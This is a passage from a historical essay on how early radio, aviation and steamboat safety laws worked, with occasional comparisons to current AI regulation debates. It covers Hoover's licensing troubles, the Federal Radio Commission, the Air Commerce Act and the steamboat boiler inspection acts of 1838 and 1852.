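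Congress wrote nineteen regulations into the Act itself. They reserved wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government and required every station to stop sending when it heard a distress call. Some of the others were of little use. The fourteenth required stations to use the minimum power needed for each message, but an inspector had no practical way to know what that minimum was. The fourth limited how quickly each burst of waves could die away, because a signal that fades fast spreads over many wavelengths. That limit suited the spark transmitters of 1912. The broadcasting stations of the 1920s sent a continuous wave that did not die away, so they met the limit automatically, and it did nothing to stop their signals from interfering with each other.

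The Secretary of Commerce and Labor (Commerce alone from 1913) issued the licences but had almost no discretion over them. He could waive the regulations where no interference would result and authorise some exceptions, such as experiments, but Congress had deliberately left him no power to refuse an ordinary applicant. The House committee compared the scheme to the register of more than 25,000 merchant ships, and the chairman of the Senate committee said that the Secretary would have to license anyone who applied. That October the Secretary asked the Attorney General whether he had any discretion, and the Attorney General said no. The Secretary had a list of stations but could not keep anyone off the air. Some recent AI laws similarly give no official the power to stop a release.

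This arrangement was reasonable in 1912, when most stations sent short telegraph messages and could take turns. Broadcasting changed that, because a station that played music all evening left no gaps. The Department of Commerce issued five licences in its new broadcasting category in November 1921 and another 453 by the following July. At first it put nearly all the stations on one wavelength, 360 metres, and left neighbouring stations to divide the hours between them. Around the start of 1923 the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, wrote in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation* that the situation was "simply intolerable" and that his department had no adequate solution without a new law.

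### Two courts and an Attorney General

Hoover had already tried to refuse a licence. The Intercity Radio Company had been sending telegrams by radio between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, he declined to issue another because he could not find a wavelength on which the company would not interfere with government or private stations. Intercity sued and won. Writing for the appeal court in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, Van Orsdel (1923) held that Hoover had a duty to issue the licence and that a court could order him to do it. The judge reasoned that Congress had meant to reduce interference and had not expected to prevent it. Hoover could choose only the wavelength, based on which he thought would cause the least interference.

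For three years the department relied on that one power and a good deal of persuasion. It assigned wavelengths, and most stations kept to them. Hoover called the industry to a conference every year from 1922 to 1925. In his 1924 address, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, he told the delegates that his minimum powers were "inadequate" for an art that kept changing, and that he depended on their cooperation. By the end of 1925 he had run out of free wavelengths and had stopped licensing new broadcasters, although the Intercity ruling implied that he could not refuse them licences.

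The Zenith Radio Corporation then stopped cooperating. Its licence let its station near Chicago broadcast for two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other hours. It also moved from its assigned 332.4 metres to 329.5, one of six wavelengths that the department had informally left to Canada. The government prosecuted, and Zenith did not dispute the facts.

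Judge James Wilkerson acquitted the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). He found that Congress had written the regulations itself and had given the Secretary no power to add more. The Act did say that a licence should state a station's hours, but he took this to refer to the Act's one rule on sharing time, which protected naval and military stations. If the phrase meant more, Congress had given the Secretary no standard for dividing the evening between Zenith and General Electric. Wilkerson doubted that such an open-ended power was constitutional, and he would not stretch an ambiguous criminal law to create one.

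The judgment was a little narrower than the Federal Judicial Center's summary, which says the court found that the Secretary had no regulatory discretion under the Act. Wilkerson accepted that Zenith's broadcasts were prohibited by the fifteenth regulation, which barred some private stations from wavelengths above 200 metres without special permission. But that regulation carried its own $100 penalty, so prosecutors could not use the heavier one for operating without a licence. The Act also allowed the government to revoke a licence for repeated breaches, but under the Intercity ruling Zenith could presumably have applied for a new one the next day.

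The two courts had left the department unsure whether it could assign wavelengths. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a note in an engineering journal, called this "the key to the whole regulation" and reported that the department had asked the Attorney General to settle it. William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, replied in July that the 1912 Act did not let the Secretary assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited time, according to Wilkerson's later summary in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (1929). The Act's first regulation let each station "designate" its own wavelength, provided it stayed outside the government's band.

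After July 1926, a broadcaster still needed a licence and Hoover still had to grant it, but its conditions had become unenforceable.

### Eight months without control

The counts come mainly from the first report of the Federal Radio Commission (1927), the body that Congress created to clear up the confusion:

- About 250 new stations came on the air, and by March 1927 there were 732 on 89 wavelengths.
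- When the new law took effect, 129 stations were using frequencies between the authorised channels.
- Forty-one American stations were on the six Canadian wavelengths or overlapping them.
- Some older stations raised their power to between five and ten times what it had been.

The authorised channels were ten kilocycles (now called kilohertz) apart. If two stations are closer than that, their waves combine in the receiver to make a whistle whose pitch is the difference between their frequencies. At two kilocycles the whistle is piercing. A station broadcasting between two channels therefore spoiled reception on both, as well as its own. Stations in the same city needed about 50 kilocycles between them, but some now had as few as two. Orestes Caldwell, one of the commissioners, said a listener might think he owned a "peanut roaster with assorted whistles".

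Caldwell had an interest in making the mess sound bad, since his commission had been set up to fix it. The figures also show that most stations behaved reasonably well. Only about one in six was off the authorised channels, although others had moved to an authorised channel assigned to another station. A minority could do this much damage because each offender harmed several stations at once.

### A commission that could refuse

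In December 1926 Congress passed a stopgap resolution, preserved in the U.S. Code, that limited new broadcasting licences to ninety days. Applicants also had to waive in writing any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act followed on 23 February 1927 and set up a commission of five members, each from a different zone of the country. Congress gave them the powers Hoover had lacked: to classify stations, assign wavelengths, and set power and hours "as public convenience, interest, or necessity requires". They could refuse a licence or renewal, subject to appeal, and could issue licences for no more than three years. From 24 April anyone broadcasting without a licence risked a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.

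The standard was very vague. Henry Bellows, another commissioner, called applying it "a rather appalling responsibility" and wondered how to weigh grand opera against lectures on the diseases of hogs. It worked better than Hoover's system because the commission had the power to apply it. The commission had little money and few staff, and had to borrow rooms from Hoover's department. Even so, within about six weeks of its first meeting it had cleared the Canadian wavelengths and reassigned the 129 stations operating between channels. In May 1927, Zenith's station became the first to use its right to a hearing, and the commission denied its request for a better frequency.

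At first the commission did not dare refuse many existing stations. In June 1927 it gave nearly all of them new wavelengths, while admitting that no plan could end interference without eliminating at least 400 stations. According to the Federal Radio Commission (1928), reception improved in the big cities, but distant stations sharing a channel still ruined it in the countryside. In March 1928 Congress intervened again. It required the commission to divide licences, wavelengths, power and hours equally among the five zones, and cut the maximum term of a broadcasting licence to three months.

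Short licences made it much easier to remove a station. The commission could wait for a licence to run out and ask the owner to show why the public needed the station, without having to prove that he had done something wrong. In May 1928 it asked this of 164 stations. It left 81 alone, cut the power of 12, put 4 on probation and kept 5 that had merged with others. The remaining 62 closed: 26 by the commission's decision, 32 because they did not make a case, and 4 by giving up their licences. The commission could decide on each station separately, whereas Parliament had to renew or drop Britain's Motor Car Act as a whole.

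That August the commission divided the 90 channels left after Canada's share. It reserved 40, eight for each zone, for powerful stations that would each have a channel to themselves at night and could reach farms far from any city. Another 35 went to regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, usually two or three to a channel, and the other 15 went to smaller groups. The plan took effect on 11 November 1928, and the commission expected it to allow excellent reception on four-fifths of the channels. It wanted the powerful stations to have their own channels because a second station on one would cut the area the first could serve from about 500,000 square miles to less than 18,000, according to evidence in a later court case.

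That case came before Wilkerson, the judge who had acquitted Zenith. A station outside Chicago, first licensed in 1924, had lost its licence in the cull and threatened to keep broadcasting. Its channel now belonged to two stations in Texas. In 1929 Wilkerson ordered the Chicago-area station to stay off the air. In 1926 he had asked what rule Congress had set for choosing between stations. He now accepted "public convenience, interest, or necessity" as an answer, because other laws already used similar words for railways and utilities. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the commission could give one station a frequency that another was already using.

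### Rules that worked from the start

Several parts of the 1912 system worked without later fixes. The officials who issued call signs had a register of who was transmitting and where, and it proved as durable as Britain's number plates. American stations still identify themselves by call signs. Broadcasters also wanted to identify themselves so that listeners could find them again.

The rule on distress calls also lasted. It was simple, foreign ships followed much the same practice under international agreements, and every operator within range could hear anyone who kept transmitting. Few people had anything to gain by breaking the rule, and any operator might one day need its protection.

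Operator licences gave officials power over individuals. The Secretary could suspend an operator's licence for up to a year for disobeying the regulations, which would deprive him of his living. To do this, the Secretary only had to decide whether the operator had broken a stated rule. A company also committed an offence if it put an unlicensed person in charge of a set, knowingly or not.

Assigning wavelengths was a different kind of task, because there were more stations than channels and giving a channel to one station meant denying it to another. The 1912 Act had not given anyone the job of choosing between them.

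### Could the courts have done it?

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that radio did not need a commission to assign wavelengths. He blamed the confusion of 1926 on the fact that nobody owned them. Land would be in chaos too, he pointed out, if one person could plant a crop on it, a second could build a house over the crop and a third could knock down the house to park cars. Ownership prevents this without a commission to allocate each field. If stations owned their wavelengths, they could sue anyone else who broadcast on them, and anyone with a better use for a wavelength could buy it.

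A Chicago court had begun to move in that direction before Congress acted. The Chicago Tribune's station, which had an audience of more than 500,000, had broadcast on 302.8 metres since December 1925, according to Moultry's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. The next year the Oak Leaves station moved to within 50 kilocycles of the Tribune's frequency. The Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on its station and had taught the public where to find it, according to Case Briefs Co's summary. In November 1926 the judge accepted that being first gave the Tribune the better right, and he kept a temporary order against Oak Leaves in force.

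Thomas Hazlett, an American economist, took the argument further in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). In his account, the Department of Commerce had in practice protected whoever used a wavelength first, and the trouble began when the government abandoned that policy in 1926. Congress then acted to stop the courts from turning first use into ownership. Its resolution making applicants sign away their claims came only weeks after the Oak Leaves ruling. Hazlett argues that the 1927 Act suited established broadcasters, who kept their wavelengths without paying for them while the commission kept newcomers out. Critics of early rules in general also charge that they favour established firms.

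The commission's own reports give him some support. At its first hearings in 1927, industry representatives were united against widening the broadcasting band, which would have made room for competitors, and the commission left the band as it was. Bellows said several hundred applicants for new stations had no hope of getting one at present. By June 1928 the commission had granted permits for 32 new stations.

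There were other reasons for keeping the band narrow, however. The commission said that widening it at once would inconvenience listeners, and many receivers of the time had trouble even with the top of the existing band. Established stations were not safe either, since all 62 that closed in 1928 already had licences. Large established stations probably benefited most from the new system, because they could make the strongest case at a hearing.

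Lawsuits also probably could not have dealt with interference over long distances. Oak Leaves was a state trial court case between two stations in the same area. According to the engineering evidence Wilkerson heard in 1929, even a 50-watt station would almost certainly cause interference beyond its own state, and a 5,000-watt station could at times spoil its channel across the whole country. Channels averaged eight stations each, so an owner who wanted a clear channel might have had to sue seven others in several states. Listeners had even less chance of a remedy, because each lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

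David Moss and Michael Fein argue in *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003) that Congress neither overlooked private ownership of wavelengths nor simply gave in to the industry. Legislators considered private ownership, they say, and rejected it because they feared that a few companies would gain control over political speech. That fear could justify limits on how many stations one company owned, but it does not show that a commission had to hand out wavelengths free of charge.

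In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission, which had replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, began to auction licences for some frequencies, much as Coase had proposed. The commission still decides what each band is for and how much power licence holders may use.

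## Rules without inspectors: aviation, 1910–1938

An aeroplane, like a radio signal, can cross a border before anyone on the ground can stop it. Louis Blériot showed this in July 1909, when he flew from France to England in 37 minutes. The following May, nineteen European states sent delegates to a conference in Paris. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes it as the first diplomatic effort to write an international law of the air.

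The delegates failed to agree. Over the next few years, individual countries and American states passed their own laws, but most either covered too little territory or assigned no one to check whether aircraft were airworthy. The United States had no national system for checking this until 1926.

### Free air or national air

By the end of June 1910 the conference had a provisional draft, which The Spectator described in *The Laws of the Air* (1910). The draft dealt mainly with balloons and airships, and covered aeroplanes only on international journeys. Balloons would carry large identifying marks, pilots would carry certificates of competence, and governments would exchange their registers every January. A state could close zones around its forts and develop any photographs it found on a foreign airship that landed in its territory.

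The Spectator saw that the marks would often be useless, because nobody could read them on a balloon above the clouds. The draft's answer came from shipping, where a captain reports his departure and shows his flag on arrival. Officials can look at a ship because it has to anchor at a port, but a balloon can come down in any field.

The delegates could probably have worked out such details. They disagreed more deeply about who controlled the air, according to a secret report written around 1913 for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military planning. Britain held that a state's sovereignty extended to the air above its soil. The German delegates, with some support, held that the air was free to all. The conference adjourned until 29 November, when the British ambassador proposed adjourning indefinitely and the others agreed.

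The Spectator approved of the delay because it thought agreeing to nothing was better than making promises that would be hard to take back. Collingridge later gave similar advice about keeping early decisions reversible. With so few aircraft flying, the delay probably did little harm at first, but it meant that a pilot landing abroad had no certificate that foreign officials were bound to recognise.

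### Two laws in one week

After the conference, British officials drafted a long bill that asserted sovereignty over the air, but the government found no time for it in Parliament. Then aeroplanes flew over the crowds at the University Boat Race and at a flying meeting at Hendon, and in May 1911 an aeroplane in Paris killed the French Minister of War and injured the Prime Minister. Parliament passed a much shorter bill, the Aerial Navigation Act, on 2 June. The Commons committee debate fills fewer than a thousand words in Hansard (1911).

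The bill originally included a penalty for flying in a way that endangered the public, but the final Act left it out. The only remaining power allowed a Secretary of State to protect the public from danger by banning aircraft from places he named, either permanently or on particular occasions. Anyone who broke a ban faced up to six months in prison, a fine of up to £200, or both. The Act did not require aircraft to be sound or pilots to be able to fly them.

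Spectators could easily see an aeroplane over a closed area, but the 1911 Act required no registration marks, so they might not know whose it was. The Committee of Imperial Defence worried about this kind of problem at Sheerness, a naval port where many people had heard an airship over the town after dark, which the Admiralty believed was foreign. Identifying the airship would not have been enough, because the Act let officials close areas only for public safety, not for national defence.

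In 1913 Parliament passed a second Act, which also allowed flying to be restricted for defence. Under the orders that followed, the military could fire on an aircraft over a prohibited area if it ignored three warning signals, given with smoke shells by day and red rockets by night. On 2 August 1914, two days before Britain entered the war, the Home Secretary used the two Acts to ban all flying over the United Kingdom, in an order printed in The Gazette (1914). The ban was much easier to enforce than a rule about careful flying, since any civil aircraft in the air was breaking it.

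Connecticut passed its law on 8 June 1911. DeLuca calls it the world's first aviation law in *Airborne Pioneers*, although the British Act was six days older. The Connecticut law was much more ambitious because it required owners to register and number their aircraft and pilots to hold licences. Governor Simeon Baldwin, a judge who had written about airship law, persuaded the legislature to pass it. The same year he asked a committee of the American Bar Association to recommend public examinations for pilots everywhere and a bond to pay for any damage they did. According to Binzer (1945) in *Civil Aviation*, the committee refused because flying was not yet a subject of general interest.

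A. Holland Forbes, a wealthy balloonist, wrote the basic draft of Connecticut's law and became the state's first Commissioner of Aeronautics, according to a 1977 paper by Harvey Lippincott reprinted in Early Aviators' *A. Holland Forbes*. Forbes also received the first licence, which Maoriland Worker's *To Control the Air* (1911) reported as far away as New Zealand. That October the state's Attorney General ruled that balloons, the aircraft for which Forbes was famous, were not airships and so fell outside the law, according to New England Aviation History's *Connecticut’s Laws Pertaining To Airships & Airplanes*.

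There was little else to regulate, since Connecticut's first reliably documented aeroplane flight had taken place only in July 1910. Lippincott calls the law a "feeble first step" to regulate a form of transport "which hardly existed". The Secretary of State, whose office mostly kept the state's records, was first responsible for enforcing it, and the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles later took over. DeLuca's history mentions no prosecutions.

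The people best able to test a pilot belonged to a private body, the Aero Club of America. According to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*, the club gave its first five licences in 1911 to established aviators, including both Wright brothers. Later applicants had to make three flights of at least five kilometres, fly figures of eight, climb above 50 metres and land within 50 metres of a chosen spot. This was a sensible test of aeroplane control, but the club could only bar unlicensed pilots from its own events, not stop them from flying elsewhere.

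Connecticut's law was early and had few staff to enforce it, but it covered who owned an aircraft and whether its pilot was competent, both of which matter for safety. It also lasted long enough to become useful. By the 1920s aeroplanes in Connecticut had to carry numbers at least three feet high, and in 1927 the state set up a separate aviation department.

### Laws that stopped at the state line

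An aeroplane flying at 90 miles an hour could cross Connecticut in a little over an hour. Officials there could punish a careless pilot from another state only if they caught him before he left, and his home state might have no aviation law.

American towns and states began using their general public safety powers to regulate aircraft in 1908, according to *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System* (Seyer, 2014). One of the first was the small town of Kissimmee, Florida. Massachusetts passed a law in 1913, and California, New York, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin were among the states that followed between 1917 and 1919.

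These laws could be precise and still miss much of the danger. In the summer of 1923, a pilot dropped advertising leaflets into a packed boxing arena in New Jersey, flying close to the stands so the wind would carry them in. Time magazine reported that he nearly broke a 1921 state law against flying below 2,000 feet over a field used for exhibitions. That law did not clearly protect people outside the entrances or among the parked cars. Its minimum penalty was a $300 fine or 90 days in jail, which Time called absurd. In Washington, a pilot interrupted a ceremonial speech by President Harding with a dangerous stunt but had broken no law.

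In 1921 a federal advisory committee on aeronautics asked the states not to pass aviation laws until Congress acted. Congress took another five years, so a state that followed the advice would have had no state or federal aviation law during that time. Opponents of state AI laws now also argue that states should wait for Congress.

Lawyers were partly responsible for the delay. An old legal maxim gave landowners everything above their land, up to the heavens, and if courts took it literally, every flight would be a trespass against hundreds of people. Some lawyers thought the country needed a constitutional amendment. DRE (2022), a teacher of American legal history, describes how a Minnesota trial judge dismissed the problem in 1923, saying that the maxim came from an age when nobody expected to use the upper air and that courts should adapt it. Congress also had to decide which of its powers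 covered aviation, and one group of lawyers wanted to treat the sky as an extension of the sea. Bills for federal regulation had failed repeatedly since 1913.

### The treaty the United States did not join

The First World War largely settled the argument of 1910, because governments had seen what aircraft could do to a country. The Paris Convention of 13 October 1919, formally the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation*, began by recognising that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. It took effect in July 1922.

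*Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention* (Bouve, 1935) lists what an aircraft needed to fly between member states. It had to carry marks showing its nationality and registration, and its owner's name and address. It needed a certificate of airworthiness, and its crew needed certificates of competence and licences. Each state issued these documents under common minimum standards, and the others had to accept them. The pilot also had to keep log books, follow shared rules on lights and signals, and land if someone on the ground signalled him to.

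Most of the technical detail was in annexes, which a permanent commission could amend without a new treaty as aircraft improved. However, the commission had no inspectors and relied on each member to check its own aircraft. Britain had the means to do this. The *Order of the Secretary of State under the Air Navigation Acts*, printed in The Gazette, provided for overhauls of passenger aircraft, access to factories, and the suspension of licences.

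The United States helped write the convention and signed it with reservations, but never ratified it. Seyer attributes this to the convention's ties to the League of Nations, which the United States had refused to join. The President did not send the convention to the Senate until June 1926. In February 1929 the State Department asked the Senate to suspend action because the Commerce Department wanted to try its own rules first (U.S. Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (MacCracken)*, 1929).

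Staying out of the convention made it harder for Americans to fly abroad. Article 5 originally barred members from admitting a non-member's aircraft without special and temporary permission, unless the two countries had their own agreement. American pilots faced this restriction at the Canadian border, and until 1927 they had no federal licence to show there. Seyer argues that the need to fly across borders led the United States to adopt the convention's main principles anyway, an effect he calls "techno-regulatory peer pressure". It worked without ratification because American pilots and airlines stood to benefit from papers that other countries would accept.

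### Why the industry wanted a law

In 1922 about 1,200 civil aeroplanes operated in the United States. Established companies ran half of them and had 12 accidents that year, injuring seven people. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old military aeroplanes for a few hundred dollars and sold rides wherever they could, had 122 accidents, injuring 100. Time took these figures from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce and listed poor equipment, lack of inspection, poor piloting and stunts among the main causes.

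That is about one accident for every fifty company aeroplanes, compared with one for every five of the others. The companies had inspections, repair shops and good fields, but they also had more experienced pilots, so we can't tell from the figures how much inspection alone contributed. The figures also don't adjust for the hours each group flew. And the Chamber represented established businesses, which had an interest in making their cheapest competitors look dangerous.

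Manufacturers had reason to support regulation. Crashes by gypsy fliers gave potential passengers a reason not to fly, and cheap war-surplus machines took sales from new ones. According to the FAA, today's American aviation regulator, industry leaders believed that the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action.

Insurers had similar reasons. Between 1919 and 1921 some of them paid out two dollars in aviation claims for every dollar they took in premiums, and nearly all of them stopped insuring aviation. They had little way to tell whether an aircraft was sound or a pilot was trained, and a federal certificate would at least show that someone had checked.

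Hoover had lobbied since 1922 for an aviation bureau in his department. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes him as the last president never to have flown in an aeroplane. The historian Nick Komons, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, gave much of the credit for the act to Coolidge's political skill.

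### How the 1926 Act worked

Congress gave Hoover wide discretion over aircraft two months before the Attorney General told him that he could not assign radio wavelengths. William MacCracken, a lawyer and wartime flying instructor, had helped draft the Act after studying European air ministries, and he became the first head of the department's new Aeronautics Branch. DRE quotes him as saying that the department needed "the great deal of discretion" it had received so that its regulations could keep pace with a new technology.

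The U.S. *Air Commerce Act* (1926) required owners to register aircraft used in interstate or foreign air commerce, which included carrying passengers for hire and flying on business. Other American owners could register if they chose. People who flew only for pleasure or within one state could therefore avoid the federal licensing system unless the state required a federal licence, as many later did.

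To get a new design approved, a manufacturer sent the Branch its drawings and calculations of the loads that each part could bear. Engineers checked them, and inspectors examined and flew an example. Approval covered later copies of the design, but an inspector could still look over each aeroplane before it received its own licence. This saved the Branch from repeating all the engineering work for every aeroplane and gave it a chance to catch any that were badly built or neglected.

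A pilot had to pass a medical examination, a written test and a flight test. The requirements depended on the work he wanted to do, and the highest grade, for carrying passengers on any route, required 200 hours of solo flying. As in Connecticut, the first licence went to the official in charge, MacCracken, who took it in April 1927 after Orville Wright declined it. The Branch could suspend or revoke a licence, which would frighten a professional pilot more than the Act's $500 civil penalty.

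The traffic rules applied to every aircraft, including those that needed no federal licence. Pilots had to stay at least 1,000 feet above towns and 500 feet up elsewhere, except when taking off or landing. They also had to give way in set situations, much as ships do. Officials could check certificates on the ground, but they had few ways to measure the height of a passing aeroplane. The large registration marks helped, because a witness could report which aircraft had flown low even if nobody could prove its exact height.

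The Branch could add to its rules without waiting for Congress, and Congress could extend the Branch's authority when it found a gap. For example, Aviation Week (1929) printed new regulations for flying schools, which the Branch had drawn up after Congress told it to rate the schools. Airlines set up the first three air traffic control centres in 1935 with the government's encouragement, and the government took them over the next year, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

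### Why flying became safer

Scheduled air travel became much safer during the 1930s, but several things changed at the same time as the law. Pratt & Whitney's Wasp engine, designed in 1925 and 1926, was more reliable and produced more power for its weight. Metal airframes replaced wood and fabric. The Post Office subsidised the airlines through mail contracts, and in 1929 paid them over $9 million more than it collected in postage on the mail they carried. That money helped pay for better aeroplanes and regular operations. The 1926 Act also provided lighted airways and other navigation aids, which helped pilots whether or not anyone enforced the safety rules.

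Accident counts from before and after the Act are also hard to compare. The 1922 figures came from a trade association, but by 1929 the Aeronautics Branch was tabulating accidents "no matter how minor". Better reporting could make flying look more dangerous as it became safer. Traffic was also growing. American airlines flew about 42 million miles in 1931 and 48 million in 1932, so the same number of crashes in both years would have meant a lower rate in 1932.

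The clearest evidence for the law's value is the government's response to a crash in 1931. On 31 March a Fokker F-10 airliner came down in Kansas, killing everyone aboard, including Knute Rockne, the country's best-known football coach. According to Origins, a history magazine, moisture had weakened the glue in the wooden wing. Passengers could not have seen the damage, and a mechanic could easily have missed it. The government grounded the type and increased its inspections of commercial aircraft, and airlines eventually turned to all-metal designs. Under the earlier state laws, nobody had the authority to ground an aircraft type across the country.

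### An agency that investigated itself

The Rockne crash also exposed a weakness in how the Branch handled accidents. The 1926 Act required the Commerce Department to investigate them and make their causes public, but Johnson describes an early Branch policy of keeping the findings secret. The Branch published general statistics on causes, but airlines could not read what investigators had learned from each other's crashes. Public interest in Rockne's death made the policy hard to defend, and the government began to release its accident reports.

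A more basic problem remained after the reports were published. The same agency wrote the safety rules, ran the radio beacons that guided pilots, and decided why aeroplanes crashed. In 1933 the new Roosevelt administration cut spending on the airways. MacCracken, by then in private practice, said this had made the lives of those who flew "a plaything of politics".

On 6 May 1935 a TWA airliner, low on fuel and looking for somewhere to land in bad weather, crashed in Missouri. Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico was among the dead. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Branch was now called, blamed faulty weather forecasts and mistakes by TWA's staff, while TWA blamed the Bureau's radio beacon. A Senate committee investigated the crash and sharply criticised the Bureau's navigation aids.

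The Bureau's investigation may still have been sound. *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XXVIII* calls it "excellent in its simplicity" and praises its recommendations. But even if its findings are right, an agency that faults an airline and clears its own equipment will have trouble persuading anyone.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved the regulation of civil aviation from the Commerce Department to an independent agency. It also gave the largest airlines the protection from competition that Hoover had refused them in 1926. The new agency controlled routes and fares. Eighteen airlines automatically received permanent certificates for the routes they already flew, while a newcomer had to show that the public needed its service. These provisions helped the airlines' revenues far more than safety, and they support the complaint that regulation tends to favour established firms.

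The Act created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents, separate from the officials who wrote the rules and ran the beacons. Two years later, in 1940, President Roosevelt abolished it and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety regulations. Congress did not fully separate investigation from rule-writing until a 1974 law made the National Transportation Safety Board an independent agency. That board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to require them.

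## Duties without a standard, and what later rules added: American steamboats, 1838–1871

In 1838, Congress passed its first safety law for any technology, to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. It rewrote the law in 1852 and 1871, so we can compare three versions of a rule for the same machine.

### The Moselle

The Moselle was built for speed and held the record for the trip between Cincinnati and St Louis. On 25 April 1838, moments after it left a landing near Cincinnati, all four of its boilers exploded at once. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing.

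Some states had already tried to prevent such accidents. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective" because each applied only to travel within one state. State aviation laws later had the same weakness.

The federal government had paid for research before it regulated steamboats. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed some 60 people, and the Treasury then funded a study of boilers by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also disproved a popular theory that the water inside split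 into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded.

Most explosions happened at or near a landing, because of how the boats pumped water into their boilers. The pump ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. The crew usually kept the fire burning to be able to leave again quickly, and as the water boiled away, the fire heated bare metal and weakened it. Rivermen knew from experience that low water in the boiler was dangerous, but they did not understand why.

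### An opinion for five dollars

*An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steamboats became law on 7 July 1838, ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months and their hulls every year. When an owner applied, the local federal judge appointed one or more "skilled and competent" people who had no stake in making engines or boilers. The inspector wrote a certificate that gave the age of the boilers and his "opinion" on whether they were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid him $5, gave one copy of the certificate to the customs official who licensed the boat, and posted another on board.

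The Act did not define a sound boiler or require any test of one. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test. The Act also did not tell the customs official what to do with an unfavourable opinion, or stop an owner from asking a second inspector for a better one. The inspector's only pay for the work was the owner's $5, which gave him a reason to be quick and agreeable. Many inspections were perfunctory, and some were fraudulent.

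Judges also had trouble finding good inspectors. They knew little about boilers themselves, and many of the people who did were disqualified because they made boilers for a living. Each inspector had to decide for himself what was safe, so a boiler that failed in one port might pass in another. Under the law Congress had written, an owner could fully comply by collecting a certificate twice a year, whatever the state of his boilers.

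Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, calls the rules "loosely worded", which is true of those on boilers and hulls, but other parts of the Act were exact. *Boiler Wrecks* describes a duty to carry "suitable" lifeboats, but the Act required a steamer of up to 200 tons to carry two boats that could each hold at least 20 people, and a larger one to carry three. This rule applied only at sea and on the larger lakes, so a river steamer like the Moselle did not have to carry any. Where it did apply, three boats might hold as few as 60 people, however many were on board.

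The Act also set an exact rule for landings. Whenever a boat stopped, the crew had to open the safety valve to keep the steam pressure down, or risk a $200 fine. Opening the valve lowered the pressure, but it didn't replace the water boiling away, and the escaping steam used up more of it. A bill that failed in 1832 would have come closer to addressing the cause by banning crews from raising steam at a stop without an adequate supply of water.

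Congress also relied on the courts. A crew member whose negligence caused a death could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. If a passenger injured in an explosion sued, the court had to treat the explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. In principle this made up for the missing standard, since the owner had to prove that he had been careful, but few people sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

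A document the U.S. Congress printed soon afterwards said the Act had helped "in some degree" but fell "far short" of protecting the public. It reported about 200 deaths in the previous year, more than the earlier average, although traffic was also growing quickly.

### A test that gave the same answer everywhere

On 28 July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay on the Hudson River. The steamboat had been racing another while carrying about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. *Boiler Wrecks* infers that an inspector must have thought two boats were enough, but the 1838 Act did not require lifeboats on a river. Congress passed a much longer Act on 30 August. It had support from both parties and from steamboat owners in the west, who wanted a better inspection system. Many owners on the east coast opposed it.

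Under the new Act, inspectors tested a boiler by filling it with water and pumping the pressure up to one and a half times what it would carry in service. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without releasing a blast of steam. A new boiler of a common size, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this one. The Treasury had to supply test instruments that gave "uniform results", so that inspectors in different ports could reach the same answer about the same boiler.

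This time Congress also dealt with low water. Every passenger steamer had to have a way to feed water to its boilers whether or not it was moving. In high-pressure boilers the water had to stay at least four inches above the flues, the tubes that carried hot gas through the boiler. An engineer who let it fall below three inches could be fined $100, and he could go to prison if the boiler then exploded. Makers had to stamp each boiler plate with their name, where it was made and the quality of the iron. Inspectors could lock one safety valve so the crew couldn't weigh it down to get more speed.

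The Act changed who inspected steamboats and who paid the inspectors. Each of the main ports got two salaried inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. Owners still paid between $20 and $35 a year, but the money went to the customs office. Customs officials could not license a passenger steamer without satisfactory evidence that it complied. Inspectors who refused to approve a boat had to give their reasons in writing. The owner could appeal, but he could not go to inspectors in another port until he had dealt with the objections.

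Pilots and engineers now needed licences, which they had to renew every year. Inspectors could revoke a licence for negligence or for failing to report a serious accident. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President, oversaw the local ones and met at least once a year. They also had to collect evidence from experienced people on why boilers exploded and what further laws were needed, and the Treasury would pass this evidence on to Congress.

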